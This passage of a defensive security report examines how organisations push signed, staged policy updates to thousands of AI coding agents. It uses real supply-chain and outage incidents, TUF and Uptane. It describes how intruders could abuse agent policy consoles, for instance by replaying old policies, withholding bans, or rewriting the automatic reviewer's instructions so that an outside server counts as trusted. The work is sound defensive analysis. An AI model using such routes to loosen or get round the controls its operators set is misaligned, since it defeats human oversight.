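Building the program a second time on separate machines and comparing the results could have caught the backdoor. An agent policy needs a similar check, because a console that signs automatically would also sign an intruder's rule. Somebody has to compare the signed policy with the change the company approved.

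CISA also found that the attackers had taken over the certificates that some victims used to sign login tokens, which let them issue themselves valid tokens. Because the attackers controlled the signing key itself, this kind of attack needs a different defence, such as requiring signatures from several separate keys.

### A wipe command from the company's own console

On 11 March 2026, intruders erased computers and phones at Stryker, a medical equipment maker based in Michigan. Stryker used Microsoft Intune, which has a web console where IT staff can set rules for all of a company's devices and erase a device remotely, for example when someone loses a phone. An anonymous source told Krebs on Security (2026) that the attackers appeared to have sent this erase command to every connected device. Cybersecurity Dive later also described the attack as an abuse of Stryker's Intune environment.

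Estimates of the damage differ widely. Handala, a group that security researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and to have shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attackers wiped thousands of devices. Stryker's size gives reason to doubt Handala's figures. According to Krebs on Security, the company's website listed 56,000 employees in 61 countries, which is 18 fewer countries than Handala claimed, and 200,000 devices would be more than three per employee.

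The attack disrupted Stryker's order processing, manufacturing and shipping, and some operations using patient-specific implants had to be postponed, according to the company's *Customer Updates* (2026). Irish news outlets reported that Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, and Stryker told investors that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings. Its medical devices stayed safe to use because they didn't depend on the company's internal Microsoft environment. Some of its hospital software, which ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds, also kept working.

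For nearly two weeks Stryker said it had found no malware. On 23 March it corrected this, saying the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, but that the file could not spread. The wiping probably didn't require malware on the wiped devices. If Krebs on Security's source is right, each device received a normal command from a service it was set up to obey, so malware scanners would have had nothing to detect.

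A week after the attack, CISA (2026) published advice for every organisation that manages devices from a central console. It recommended giving each administrator role only the permissions it needs and limiting which users and devices the role can act on. It also recommended phishing-resistant login methods and approval from a second administrator's account before any high-impact change. CISA's examples of such changes include wiping devices and changing scripts, roles or configurations, so a new agent policy would belong on the list.

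Each measure would have a drawback for the company with 5,000 agents. If ten administrators each controlled 500 agents, a thief with one account could reach only those 500. But the ban on the customer database would then take ten separate edits, unless the company also kept one role that covered all the agents, and an intruder would look for that role. Phishing-resistant login helps prevent a common kind of account theft, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes over a session after the administrator has logged in. Requiring a second person's approval would delay the ban until that person responded.

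The Stryker incident also shows a limit of Anthropic's advice to use device management for stronger enforcement. Device management protects against a disobedient user or an intruder in the agent vendor's console, but not against an intruder in the device-management console, who can change the agents' rules and erase the laptops they run on.

An organisation that follows CISA's advice for all its own administrators can still be exposed through a supplier's credentials. In October 2026 an attacker used compromised credentials to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of organisations that relied on ConnectWise, whose software IT contractors use to manage their clients' systems. Jones (2026) reported on the intrusion as it unfolded in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*. Two days later, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX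 enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the campaign to a state-backed group that had used an AI agent system to speed up the work.

### A security scanner that stole passwords

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known weaknesses, and many companies run it automatically each time they build a new version of their products. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, describes how attackers took over Trivy twice within a month.

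In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful credential from the Trivy project. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected the labels of older versions, so users who asked for a version they already trusted received malicious code too. The code collected passwords and keys and then let the genuine scan run, so the results looked normal. The team removed the malicious releases after about three hours, but the attackers published more on 22 March. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded affected copies from its service during a period of more than three days.

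The European Commission was one of the victims. CERT-EU (2026), the cyber-security service for the EU's institutions, reports that the Commission received the malicious version "through normal software update channels". The attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March, and its security centre received the first alerts on 24 March. The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, relating to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service.

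The same compromise reached LiteLLM, an AI gateway that companies place between their applications and AI models so that one program can pass requests to many providers. Its developers ran Trivy as a safety check while building each release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, report the company's understanding that the malicious scanner read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish its releases, and that the attackers used them on 24 March to publish two malicious versions. The Python Package Index, the public site that distributes LiteLLM's releases, blocked both after about 40 minutes.

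Dholakia and Jaff named three weaknesses in their own process. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets were long-lived passwords, so they still worked after they were stolen. The build also didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up the malicious one. Correcting any of these weaknesses would probably have prevented the malicious releases or made them harder. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, quotes the company as saying that customers who ran its official packaged image were not affected, because that image uses fixed versions of its dependencies. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company released a clean version on 30 March through a rebuilt process with isolated environments.

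Adopting new versions slowly protected people in this episode. Aqua's paid product contained no malicious code because it lags behind the free version and Aqua's staff review each change before adopting it. LiteLLM's developers now plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. A 24-hour wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases and the new Trivy version of 19 March. It would not have stopped the redirected labels, because they appeared to be years old. Users can defend against redirected labels only by recording the exact file's fingerprint and refusing any file that doesn't match it.

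Neither defence transfers easily to a policy channel. An agent runtime that checks for policy every hour is designed to accept the newest version, because an administrator who bans access to customer records needs agents to apply the ban that day. Delaying updates is also risky for ordinary software, because flaws stay unrepaired. After the SolarWinds attack, CISA told Orion users to install all further updates within 48 hours of release.

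A policy layer can also be compromised again if its credentials are not all replaced. An administrator who finds an intruder's rule in the console will naturally delete the rule and change the password. But the intruder may also have created a second account, copied an access key or gained the right to edit the repository that holds the policy. Unless the administrator finds all of these, the intruder can come back and restore the rule, just as the attackers returned to Trivy three days later.

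### Data that skipped the tests for code

On 12 June 2025, a single faulty policy record disrupted Google Cloud and many services that run on it, including Spotify, Discord and Shopify. The record went to Service Control, the system that checks whether the sender of a request to Google's cloud services has permission and whether the customer is within its quota. A rule engine similarly decides whether an agent may use a tool.

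According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company added code for a new kind of quota check to Service Control on 29 May and released it region by region. The gradual release revealed no problem because the code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. On 12 June, Google added such a policy with some fields left blank by mistake, and its database copied the policy around the world within seconds. The new code then ran for the first time, in every region at once, and crashed when it reached the blank fields. Each copy of Service Control restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

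Some copies may have failed in another way. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) measured the responses customers received during the outage. Spotify's requests were repeatedly rejected as unauthorised, although users were still logged in. ThousandEyes infers that part of the system had read the blank fields as meaning that nobody had permission. In either case the check failed closed, so legitimate requests failed too. GitHub had a smaller failure of the same kind in January 2026, when a missing policy blocked some Copilot features.

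According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google engineers were at work within two minutes, knew the cause within ten, and were rolling out a fix after about 40. They were this fast partly because the new code had an emergency off switch. But as the copies of Service Control restarted, they all sent requests to the same underlying systems at once and overloaded them. Engineers had to slow the restart, which took another two hours and 40 minutes. Google said it should have made each copy wait for a random and growing interval before trying again.

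A year earlier, CrowdStrike had a failure similar to Google's. Its security program, the Falcon sensor, runs in the core of Windows so that it can stop malicious software early. On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from the company crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

The file contained detection rules, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that the sensor had supported since a release in February. The definition of this rule type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in the first several files that CrowdStrike released, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed a 21st value. The file of 19 July contained a rule with a specific entry in that field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value,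 it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

An automatic checker had approved the file beforehand. It relied on the written definition, which had 21 fields, and nobody had tested the new rules in the part of the sensor that would read them.

CrowdStrike tested programs much more thoroughly than data. Each new version of the Windows sensor went through stress tests, fault-injection tests and Microsoft's certification process. A new rule file could go out between versions after the automatic check, without a staged rollout. The company describes these files as "configuration data; it is not code". This description is accurate, but the data determined which code ran, and some of that code had never run before. CrowdStrike (2024) also calls the files "like instruction manuals for sensors" and explains that they change when an administrator edits the company's policy. They therefore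 closely resemble the policy files that agents fetch.

CrowdStrike sent data out quickly so that it could respond to new attacks without rewriting its program, and Google did so because it manages customers' quotas globally. Companies want a remote policy layer for AI agents for much the same reasons, and are likely to be tempted to send out policy updates just as quickly.

Agent products already have one of the conditions that led to CrowdStrike's failure. The list of settings that Anthropic's console checks a policy against may not match the version of Claude Code on every machine, so a policy could pass the check and still work differently on some of the 5,000 machines. A crash like Google's is unlikely because Claude Code skips most invalid entries. But the code that skips them rarely runs, so somebody should test it with deliberately broken policies before each release.

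CrowdStrike's recovery took longer than Google's. About 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. Google could repair its own servers, but the machines CrowdStrike had crashed were in its customers' offices, and any that couldn't finish starting couldn't download a corrected file.

### What a staged rollout saves and what it costs

After these failures, CrowdStrike began releasing rule files in stages, and Google promised not to let such data spread worldwide without testing and monitoring. CrowdStrike sends a new file to a small group of machines, then to successively larger groups. At each stage it waits, collects measurements, and withdraws the file if something goes wrong. Customers can also now choose when and where to accept new files.

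Suppose the company with 5,000 agents does the same. A new rule goes first to 50 agents (1%). After two hours without trouble it goes to 10%, and after two more hours it goes to everyone. If agents check for updates hourly, even a rule released to everyone at once takes an average of 30 minutes to arrive.

| | Released to all at once | Released in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that receive a faulty rule, if staff withdraw it after two hours | 5,000 | 50 |
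| Total time agents spend under the faulty rule | 10,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Agents still without an urgent, correct rule after one hour | 0 | 4,950 |
| Average wait for the urgent rule | 30 minutes | About 4 hours 17 minutes |

A fault caught in the first stage of a rollout reaches 50 machines instead of 5,000. But if the update is a rule to stop agents that are reading live customer records, the other 4,950 agents keep reading them while staff watch the first 50.

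Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how often rules are faulty and how the harm from a faulty rule compares with the harm from delaying a correct one. Staging adds 18,900 agent-hours of waiting to every correct rule and prevents 9,900 agent-hours under each faulty rule it catches. If one rule in a hundred is faulty, staging is worthwhile only when an hour under the faulty rule does at least 189 times as much harm as an hour without the correct one. Staging is clearly right for a change of default model, because the delay does almost no harm. It may well be wrong for the database ban, unless a fault in the ban could stop work that people urgently need.

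The calculation assumes that the first group reveals the fault, which a group of 50 will not always do. It would have revealed the fault in CrowdStrike's file almost immediately, because the file crashed the machines that loaded it. But if a fault affects only one agent in a hundred, the chance that it appears at least once among 50 randomly chosen agents is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. In a group of 500, the chance is over 99%. The group also has to be representative. If the first 50 agents all belong to the IT department and never touch customer records, the company learns very little about a rule on customer records.

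In Google's release, the new code reached every region without once running, which shows that even a large, representative group can fail to test a change. To avoid this, the company should have one agent in the first group attempt the forbidden action on a dummy database, and another do a similar task that the rule ought to allow. If the forbidden action succeeds or the allowed task fails, the rule isn't ready. This test takes a few minutes, and for an urgent ban it might replace the longer wait.

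Codex and Copilot accept separate rules for different groups, so an administrator can approximate staging by giving a new rule to one group first and copying it to the others later. But this limits an intruder's reach only if the server enforces it, because anyone who controls the console can otherwise skip it.

With enforced stages, an intruder who sent a destructive setting would reach 50 machines in the first two hours, giving staff a chance to stop the rest. Stryker might have lost far fewer devices this way. But the company running the agents also needs a way to skip the stages in an emergency, and an intruder will claim there is one. The company could reserve the fast route for rules that ban a particular tool or server. The route should not accept a ban on everything, because an intruder or a typing error could then halt all the agents at once.

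Staging would have been little use against the SolarWinds backdoor, because attackers who can wait for months will do nothing visible until every stage has passed. Someone therefore needs to read any change that contains a program or a new network address before it goes to even one machine.

### What applies to AI agents and what doesn't

The part of an agent policy that names programs to run is much the same as a software update, so the lessons of SolarWinds and Trivy apply fully to it. Permission rules are closer to the data that caused the failures at Google and CrowdStrike. A company should test these rules in every version of the actual runtime that its staff use, and include some deliberately blank and broken entries.

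Written instructions rarely fail visibly. Unlike a crashed machine, which is easy to count, an agent with a badly worded instruction keeps working and may just break its other rules slightly more often. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt change, with its 3% drop on one evaluation, passed internal testing for this reason.

A short trial would miss a change of that size. Suppose agents respect a prohibition in 91.2% of tasks, the rate in Banerjee and colleagues' tests, and a new instruction lowers this to 88.2%. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need to check about 1,600 tasks with the new instruction and 1,600 with the old one to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 50 agents in the first group, each would have to complete 32 tasks in which the prohibition mattered, and somebody would have to check every one. The company would probably need even more tasks, because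 failures cluster in certain kinds of task. It would do better to test new wording on many simulated tasks before release and use the first group to look for obvious problems.

Instructions can also lie dormant, as Google's code did. An instruction about records under a legal hold has no effect until someone asks an agent to delete one, which may happen months after the rollout has passed every stage. Simulated tasks help here too, because a tester can create the rare situation on purpose.

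Agents are safer in one respect than the devices at Stryker, which carry out any genuine wipe command they receive. A model may refuse a malicious instruction or warn the user, as Claude sometimes did in Barclay's demonstration, but it can do this only with written instructions.

Agents are also easier to restore than crashed Windows machines because they can still fetch a corrected rule, unless the policy has damaged the runtime or run a harmful program. Undoing what the agents did in the meantime is harder. CrowdStrike's customers mostly needed to get their computers running again, but a company whose agents spent an hour sending wrong refunds or emailing customer records would have to trace each action separately and could not recall the emails.

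## How do over-the-air update systems withstand a stolen key?

Over-the-air update systems withstand a stolen key by requiring more than one key to approve an update, and by letting the owner replace a key without visiting every device. The Update Framework (TUF) does this for software in general, and Uptane adapts it to cars. TUF grew out of an updater for Tor, a program for anonymous browsing. Mathewson (2009), who developed the updater, assumed that an attacker could control the servers that distribute the software, and possibly the main server too. Even then, the attacker could at most block updates, and users could detect this.

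### Why an encrypted connection and one signature are not enough

TLS, the encryption protocol that protects ordinary web pages, lets a client confirm which server it has reached and stops outsiders from altering files in transit. It gives no protection if an intruder controls the server. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that a server has to keep its TLS key in memory on a machine that faces the public internet. The client also accepts any server that a certificate authority vouches for, so one authority's mistake can expose every client. VeriSign, for example, once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an impostor.

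A signature on the file itself is stronger, because the signer can keep the key on a separate machine. An intruder on the server then can't forge a new file but can still resend an old one. Suppose yesterday's policy let agents read the customer database and today's forbids it. Yesterday's file still has a genuine signature, so resending it could restore the permission. This is called a replay attack, or a rollback attack when it returns a client to an older version.

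The intruder can also answer every request for updates with the file the client already has, so the client never learns of the ban. Samuel and colleagues call this a freeze attack.

An attacker who can use the only signing key can approve anything, and sometimes doesn't need to steal the key to use it. In August 2008 an intruder used a signing system at Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux, to sign malicious copies of a remote-login program. Red Hat believed the key never left the special hardware that held it, but its customers had no secure way to stop accepting the signed files. At about the same time, an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, another version of Linux. Fedora distributed a replacement key signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had.

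Samuel and colleagues treat an attacker who can get any file signed as equivalent to one who has the key. An agent console that signs automatically is open to this attack. The update systems they examined in 2010, including those of Firefox and several versions of Linux, relied on TLS, a single signature or both, and none used signed files to show that an update was recent.

### How The Update Framework divides the work

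TUF divides the power of a single key among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs a different small file of information about the updates. These files contain fingerprints, short codes that are computed from a file's contents and change if the contents do.

The last column of the table follows Samuel and colleagues' analysis. It assumes that the thief has enough of the role's keys to sign for it and can also answer clients' requests.

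| Role | What its file lists | What the file mainly prevents | What a thief can do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many must sign | Continued use of a stolen key | Anything, by naming new keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The name, size and fingerprint of each update | Forged updates | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets file | Mixtures of old and new files | Nothing immediately |
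| Timestamp | The version and fingerprint of the current snapshot file | Replays and long freezes | Hide new updates until another file expires |

A client that checks for updates goes through the files in a fixed order:

1. It brings its root file up to date, one version at a time. It accepts each new root file only if enough keys from the previous file and enough keys from the new one have signed it.
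2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date. If the version is the same as last time, nothing has changed and the check ends.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the timestamp file. It rejects a snapshot that moves any targets file back to a lower version or drops one from the list.
4. It downloads the targets file, whose version must match the snapshot.
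5. It downloads the update, reading no more than the listed size, and compares the fingerprint. The size limit stops an attacker from filling the disk with endless data.

Version numbers stop a replay only if the client has already received a newer version. A newly installed client has received nothing, so it depends on the expiry date. Expiry dates also limit how long a freeze can last, because the attacker eventually runs out of files that are still valid. Expiry dates work only if the client's clock is correct, since an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired file look current.

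An attacker who steals the targets keys still cannot deliver a forged update unless the timestamp and snapshot files also point to the forged targets file. Samuel and colleagues warn that this may be a small obstacle, because some projects let a server sign both files automatically. In those projects, the targets keys provide most of the protection. TUF's current specification forbids automated keys for any role that clients ultimately rely on for the files they install, and it recommends keeping every required role's keys offline except the timestamp key.

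The root role's keyholders cancel a stolen key by publishing a new root file without it. A laptop that has been off for a year can still catch up, because it follows the root files in sequence. The new root file can also repair a fast-forward attack, in which an intruder publishes very high version numbers so that clients reject later genuine files as out of date. When the timestamp or snapshot keys change, the client deletes its stored copies of those files, including the false version numbers. If a thief gets enough root keys, however, The Update Framework advises assuming that the attackers have taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

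Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the frequent re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That objection is weaker for agent policies than for most software, because an intruder who is already using an agent to read customer records has a strong reason to hold back the rule that would stop them.

A company could adopt TUF and still be open to replays if its software implements the checks incorrectly. Vulners' *OSV:CVE 2022 29173* describes such a flaw, since fixed, in a version of TUF written in the Go programming language. The client compared some new version numbers with zero instead of with the last version it had accepted, so the rollback check always passed.

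### Two keys out of three

With threshold signing, a thief must steal several keys to take over one role. Samuel and colleagues recommend it for the root and targets roles, and consider one key usually enough for each of the other two.

Suppose three people each hold a targets key, any two of them can approve an update, and a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each key. The thief has a 0.7125% chance of stealing exactly two keys (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) and a 0.0125% chance of stealing all three (0.05³). The total chance of stealing enough keys to approve an update is 0.725%, about a seventh of the 5% risk with a single key.

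Requiring more signatures also makes the owner more likely to get locked out. In the last column below, the owner has an independent 5% chance of losing each key, perhaps because a device fails.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the owner can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.26% |

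Samuel and colleagues suggest two of two as the smallest arrangement, and it resists theft better than a single key. But if either keyholder lost a key, the company could not publish a new policy until it used the root role to name a replacement. Two of three seems better for a policy that may need to change within hours.

These figures depend heavily on the thefts being independent. If all three keys are on one laptop, anyone who steals its contents has all of them, and the risk goes back to 5%. If the keys are stored separately but guarded by the same login system, and there is an extra 1% chance that an intruder breaks into that system, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%. That is more than double the 0.725% risk for independent thefts.

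Keys held by one team often share risks of this kind. The same fake email may fool all three colleagues, and the same IT administrator may have access to all three computers. Samuel and colleagues also recommend generating keys with different software, because faults in key-generating programs have produced thousands of guessable keys. The signers should also examine the change on separate machines, because an intruder on a shared console could show them a harmless rule while they sign a different one.

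Replacing keys regularly keeps a thief from accumulating usable ones. If each of the company's three keys has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, and nobody notices a theft or replaces a key, then over five years each key has a 22.6% chance of being stolen, and the chance that a thief holds at least two is 13.0%. If the company replaces all three keys every year, the chance that a thief holds at least two current keys at any point in the five years is 3.6%.

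### Two repositories for a car

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the brakes and door locks. Manufacturers want a server to choose the right software for each car automatically, so the server needs a signing key online. If that key could approve any software, one break-in at the server could put every car at risk.

Uptane separates approving software from choosing what a particular car installs. The Image repository holds the approved software and is controlled by people, who update it fairly rarely. The Director repository is an automated service that looks up a car and signs instructions for what each of its units should install.

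In full verification, a unit checks the root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files from both repositories. It accepts software only if both repositories list the same size and fingerprint for it. An intruder who controls the Director can therefore choose only from software the Image repository already offers. Uptane recommends two further entries that can narrow the choice. A hardware identifier prevents a unit from installing software for a different model, and a release counter prevents it from reverting to an older version.

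An intruder with the Director's online keys could still withhold updates. A car normally ends its update check once the Director reports that there is nothing new, and the intruder can keep signing that report. Uptane protects cars better against fake updates than against withheld ones, at least until the manufacturer notices and replaces the Director's keys.

Some units are too slow to check more than one signature, so Uptane allows them to use partial verification, which covers only the Director's targets file. According to Uptane's deployment advice, someone with the Director's targets key and access to the car's internal network could make such a unit install malicious software. These units also have no truly secure way to cancel a key, because they don't process root files. Every car must have at least one more capable unit, the Primary, that performs full verification and passes updates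 on. A laptop can easily check several signatures, so an agent runtime has no similar reason to use partial verification.

The car's Primary also sends the Director a signed list of the software on each unit, along with a report of any attack a unit has detected. This helps the manufacturer notice a car that has stopped receiving updates.

Uptane assumes that an attacker may control either repository but not both. It leaves protection against tampering during software development to other tools. TUF doesn't cover such tampering either, so neither design would have caught the SolarWinds backdoor.

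### What the vehicle rules require

Two United Nations regulations cover update security for carmakers in the countries that apply them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), known as R155, covers cyber-security and lists threats that include theft of a software provider's keys, replays that downgrade a unit's software, and attacks that block updates. An approval authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type if the manufacturer's risk assessment leaves out any threat on the list.

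R155 states its countermeasures in general terms, so a manufacturer can use Uptane or another design. It requires security controls on how the manufacturer stores keys, which makes theft less likely, whereas TUF and Uptane also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. To counter replays, R155 requires the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. An old but genuine update would pass if the vehicle checked only those two properties, so a careful manufacturer should also check the update's age.

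UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. According to the certification company UL, one of its requirements is to establish that each update is authentic and intact. The regulation also covers the manufacturer's records, which include an update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it has passed its tests. Drivers should be able to find out what an update changes, how long it will take and whether it succeeded.

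A company could keep a similar record for each change to its agents' policy. If someone later found an unexpected rule on a laptop, staff could check the record to see whether anybody had approved it.

### One policy file for 5,000 agents

Suppose the company with 5,000 agents publishes its policy through TUF. The IT department installs the first root file on every machine through device management. Three people in different departments hold root keys, three others hold targets keys, and each role needs two signatures. Every hour, a server signs a new timestamp file that is valid for two hours.

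At 14:00 two keyholders sign version 42 of the policy, which bans access to the customer database. Each agent finds the new version at its next hourly check. The table shows the worst an intruder could do, assuming they also control the server that distributes the files.

| Keys the intruder holds | Worst result |
|---|---|
| None | Agents miss the ban for two to three hours, then detect a problem |
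| Timestamp | Agents miss the ban until the old snapshot, targets or root file expires |
| Timestamp, snapshot and one targets key | Agents miss the ban until the old targets or root file expires |
| Timestamp, snapshot and two targets keys | Agents accept any policy the intruder writes |
| Two root keys | The same, and the intruder can replace every other key |

Without any keys, the intruder can keep replaying the last timestamp file from before the ban for up to two hours. After that, each agent's next check fails, so every agent detects the problem within three hours. TUF does not specify what happens then, so the company has to choose whether its agents stop or carry on.

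The lifetime of the other files matters if the timestamp key is stolen too. If they are valid for a year, a thief could hide the ban for most of a year unless somebody noticed. But if the targets file is valid for only a week, two people have to sign it every week even when no rule has changed, and if they forget, all 5,000 agents' policies will expire on the same day. Samuel and colleagues suggest a lifetime close to the expected time between changes, which might be a week or two for a company that often revises its rules. They accept a lifetime of several years for the root file, because each use exposes its keys to some risk.

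Staff could notice a problem sooner if each agent's runtime sent back a signed report of its policy version, as cars do under Uptane. They could see at 16:00 that 4,900 agents had version 42 and 100 still had version 41. An intruder might block the reports, but 100 missing reports would also be a reason to investigate.

The snapshot role adds little when the policy is a single file, but it becomes useful when the policy has several files that must match. For example, one file might ban access to "customer systems" while another lists the servers that count as customer systems. Without a snapshot, an intruder could combine the new ban with last month's list, so the ban would not cover the newest server.

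Version numbers make it slower to undo a mistake. If version 42 blocks the payroll system, staff can't put version 41 back, because agents would reject it as a replay. They have to publish the old text as version 43, with two new signatures.

Separating approval from choice, as Uptane does, could reduce this delay. The keyholders could approve several policies in advance, including one that bans access to customer data, and an online service could assign these policies to agents. An administrator could then impose the ban without waiting for anyone to sign. An intruder who took over the service could choose only among the approved policies, so the company would have to remove old, permissive ones from the list. The arrangement would help only in emergencies that somebody had foreseen.

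In every version of this scheme, the runtime performs the checks. The runtime's vendor can replace it through an ordinary software update, so an intruder in the vendor's release process could remove the checks without stealing any of the company's keys.

### Signed bundles and agent products

Open Policy Agent, the rule engine described earlier, has a simpler form of protection. Companies can distribute rules and data in archives called bundles, which each copy of the engine downloads at intervals. A company can sign a list of fingerprints of the bundle's files. The engine checks the signature with a public key that an administrator has configured. If the check fails, the engine rejects the bundle and keeps its current rules.

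This stops an intruder who controls only the bundle server from changing a rule. The engine's built-in check has long required exactly one signature per bundle, so a thief needs only one key. A company that wants two signatures can supply its own verification program.

A signature on a bundle doesn't show whether a newer bundle exists. An engine may accept last month's bundle, depending on the rest of the company's set-up. Staff can check by offering an old bundle to a test engine.

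Two agent products have features with similar aims. Codex's stored policy has an expiry date, and Claude Code checks with Anthropic's server before it applies the riskiest stored settings. Both features limit replays from the laptop's disk, but neither shows who wrote the policy.

Vendors write their public guides for administrators and may well have protections that the guides don't describe. Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub could require several keys internally without telling customers, so the lack of any mention is not evidence either way. A customer who needs to know can ask the vendor how many keys it takes to approve a policy and what a client does with an old but genuine policy.

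The customer should also ask who holds the signing keys. If the vendor signs every customer's policy with its own keys, a thief who steals enough of those keys could write rules for all customers. If each customer signs its own policy and the runtime checks that signature, an intruder on the vendor's policy server could withhold a customer's rules but couldn't write new ones.

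## How can the harm from one authorised administrator be limited?

To limit the harm one administrator can do, a company can restrict what a remote policy may contain, ask users to accept risky changes, require a second administrator's approval, and check that the policy service carries out its instructions. Signatures don't prevent this harm. If an administrator with the right to sign issues a rule that opens the customer database to every agent, the rule gets a valid signature, and so does the same rule from a thief who has logged in to that administrator's account. *PCM* (2026), a design for signed messages between agents, also notes that checking a signature establishes only that the signer signed, so the signer may still be wrong.

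In late October 2026 an attacker withdrew an estimated $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) summarises the company's preliminary account, which reported no evidence that the private keys to its wallets had leaked. An earlier update suggested that the attacker may have got in through a staff laptop. If the preliminary account holds up, the attacker may have got Binance's own systems to sign the withdrawals.

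### Rules that can only take permissions away

With restrict-only rules, an agent may do only what both the local rules on a laptop and the remote policy allow, so the remote policy can never permit an action that the local rules don't. If the remote policy overrides the local rules, the agent may do everything the remote policy allows. Some settings instead add the remote permissions to the local ones, so the agent may do anything that either allows.

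Suppose the local rules let an agent read code, run tests and query a test database.

| What the remote policy allows | Restrict-only: L ∩ R | Override: R | Addition: L ∪ R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and running tests | Reading code and running tests | Reading code and running tests | All three local actions |
| Everything, including the customer database | All three local actions | Everything | Everything |
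| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | All three local actions |

If a channel can only restrict what agents may do, an intruder who controls it can stop the agents but can't give them access to the customer database. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes an agent runtime that authorises tools this way, by intersecting policies.

In Codex, remote command rules can only add restrictions. OpenAI requires each one to be either "prompt", which makes the agent ask the user first, or "forbidden". It can't be "allow". Codex combines these rules with the ones on the laptop and applies the most restrictive decision. Suppose a programmer has told Codex to stop asking about a command that publishes code. According to OpenAI, Codex saves this choice in the user's own rules, so later runs skip the question. A remote rule can bring the question back or forbid the command,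 but it can't remove a question that the local rules require. The developer who added the feature wrote in *cloud requirements* (gt-oai, 2026) that a rule requiring a command to always be allowed didn't seem to make sense, but that colleagues were welcome to overrule this.

Other settings in the same Codex file can grant permissions. By default, Codex adds the remote list of permitted network addresses to the user's own (the union in the table). However, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the remote list can't switch on network access that the agent's sandbox keeps off. The file can also name programs to run and rewrite part of the instructions for the automatic reviewer, a model that decides on approval requests in place of the user. An intruder could use those instructions to describe an outside server as trusted. OpenAI's own file, which appears in *Running Codex safely*,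 blocks certain web addresses and live web fetching but also lets the agent contact other programs on the same machine.

OpenAI tells administrators to name scripts that device management has already installed, because Codex doesn't deliver scripts. If Codex ran only those scripts, an intruder in the web console would have little to run. But this is only advice in OpenAI's guide, so a company should test whether Codex refuses a command from anywhere else.

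Even a strictly restrict-only channel leaves several gaps. One is that an intruder can remove earlier remote restrictions, as long as the result stays within what the local rules (L) allow. If the company banned access to the customer database through the remote channel and the local rules contain no such ban, an intruder can lift it by deleting the remote rule. An administrator who imposes an urgent ban remotely should therefore copy it into the local rules within a few days.

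The ceiling's protection also depends on the person who sets it. If L allows everything, then L ∩ R equals R. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which studies how an agent's security controls fit together, observes that narrowing permissions at each step can't help when an attacker chose the original grant. So the person who edits the remote policy shouldn't also control the rules on the laptops, though in a small company one IT administrator often does both.

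The formula doesn't limit written instructions, because they don't add to the set of permitted actions. An agent that may edit code can follow an instruction to write worse code without going outside L.

A restrict-only channel can still halt work, even by accident. In Codex, an empty list of approved tool servers disables every tool server, so a half-finished edit could stop work that depends on them.

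### Asking the user first

Claude Code instead requires the user to approve the riskiest remote settings. These include hooks and other settings that run a command, proxy addresses, log destinations, settings that tell the sandbox which program files to use, and changes that weaken the sandbox or let its proxy read traffic.

For some sandbox settings, as for telemetry, the direction of a change determines whether it needs approval. A rule that only denies the sandbox access to credentials takes effect silently, but one that passes a credential to the proxy needs approval.

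The list changes from one release to the next. Many of the sandbox settings began to need approval in version 2.1.251, and instruction text stopped needing it in version 2.1.260. The changes an intruder could make silently therefore depend partly on which version each laptop runs.

With an ordinary saved login, Claude Code remembers an approval and normally asks again only when settings that require approval change. An unexpected dialog is therefore a useful warning in a company that rarely adds hooks.

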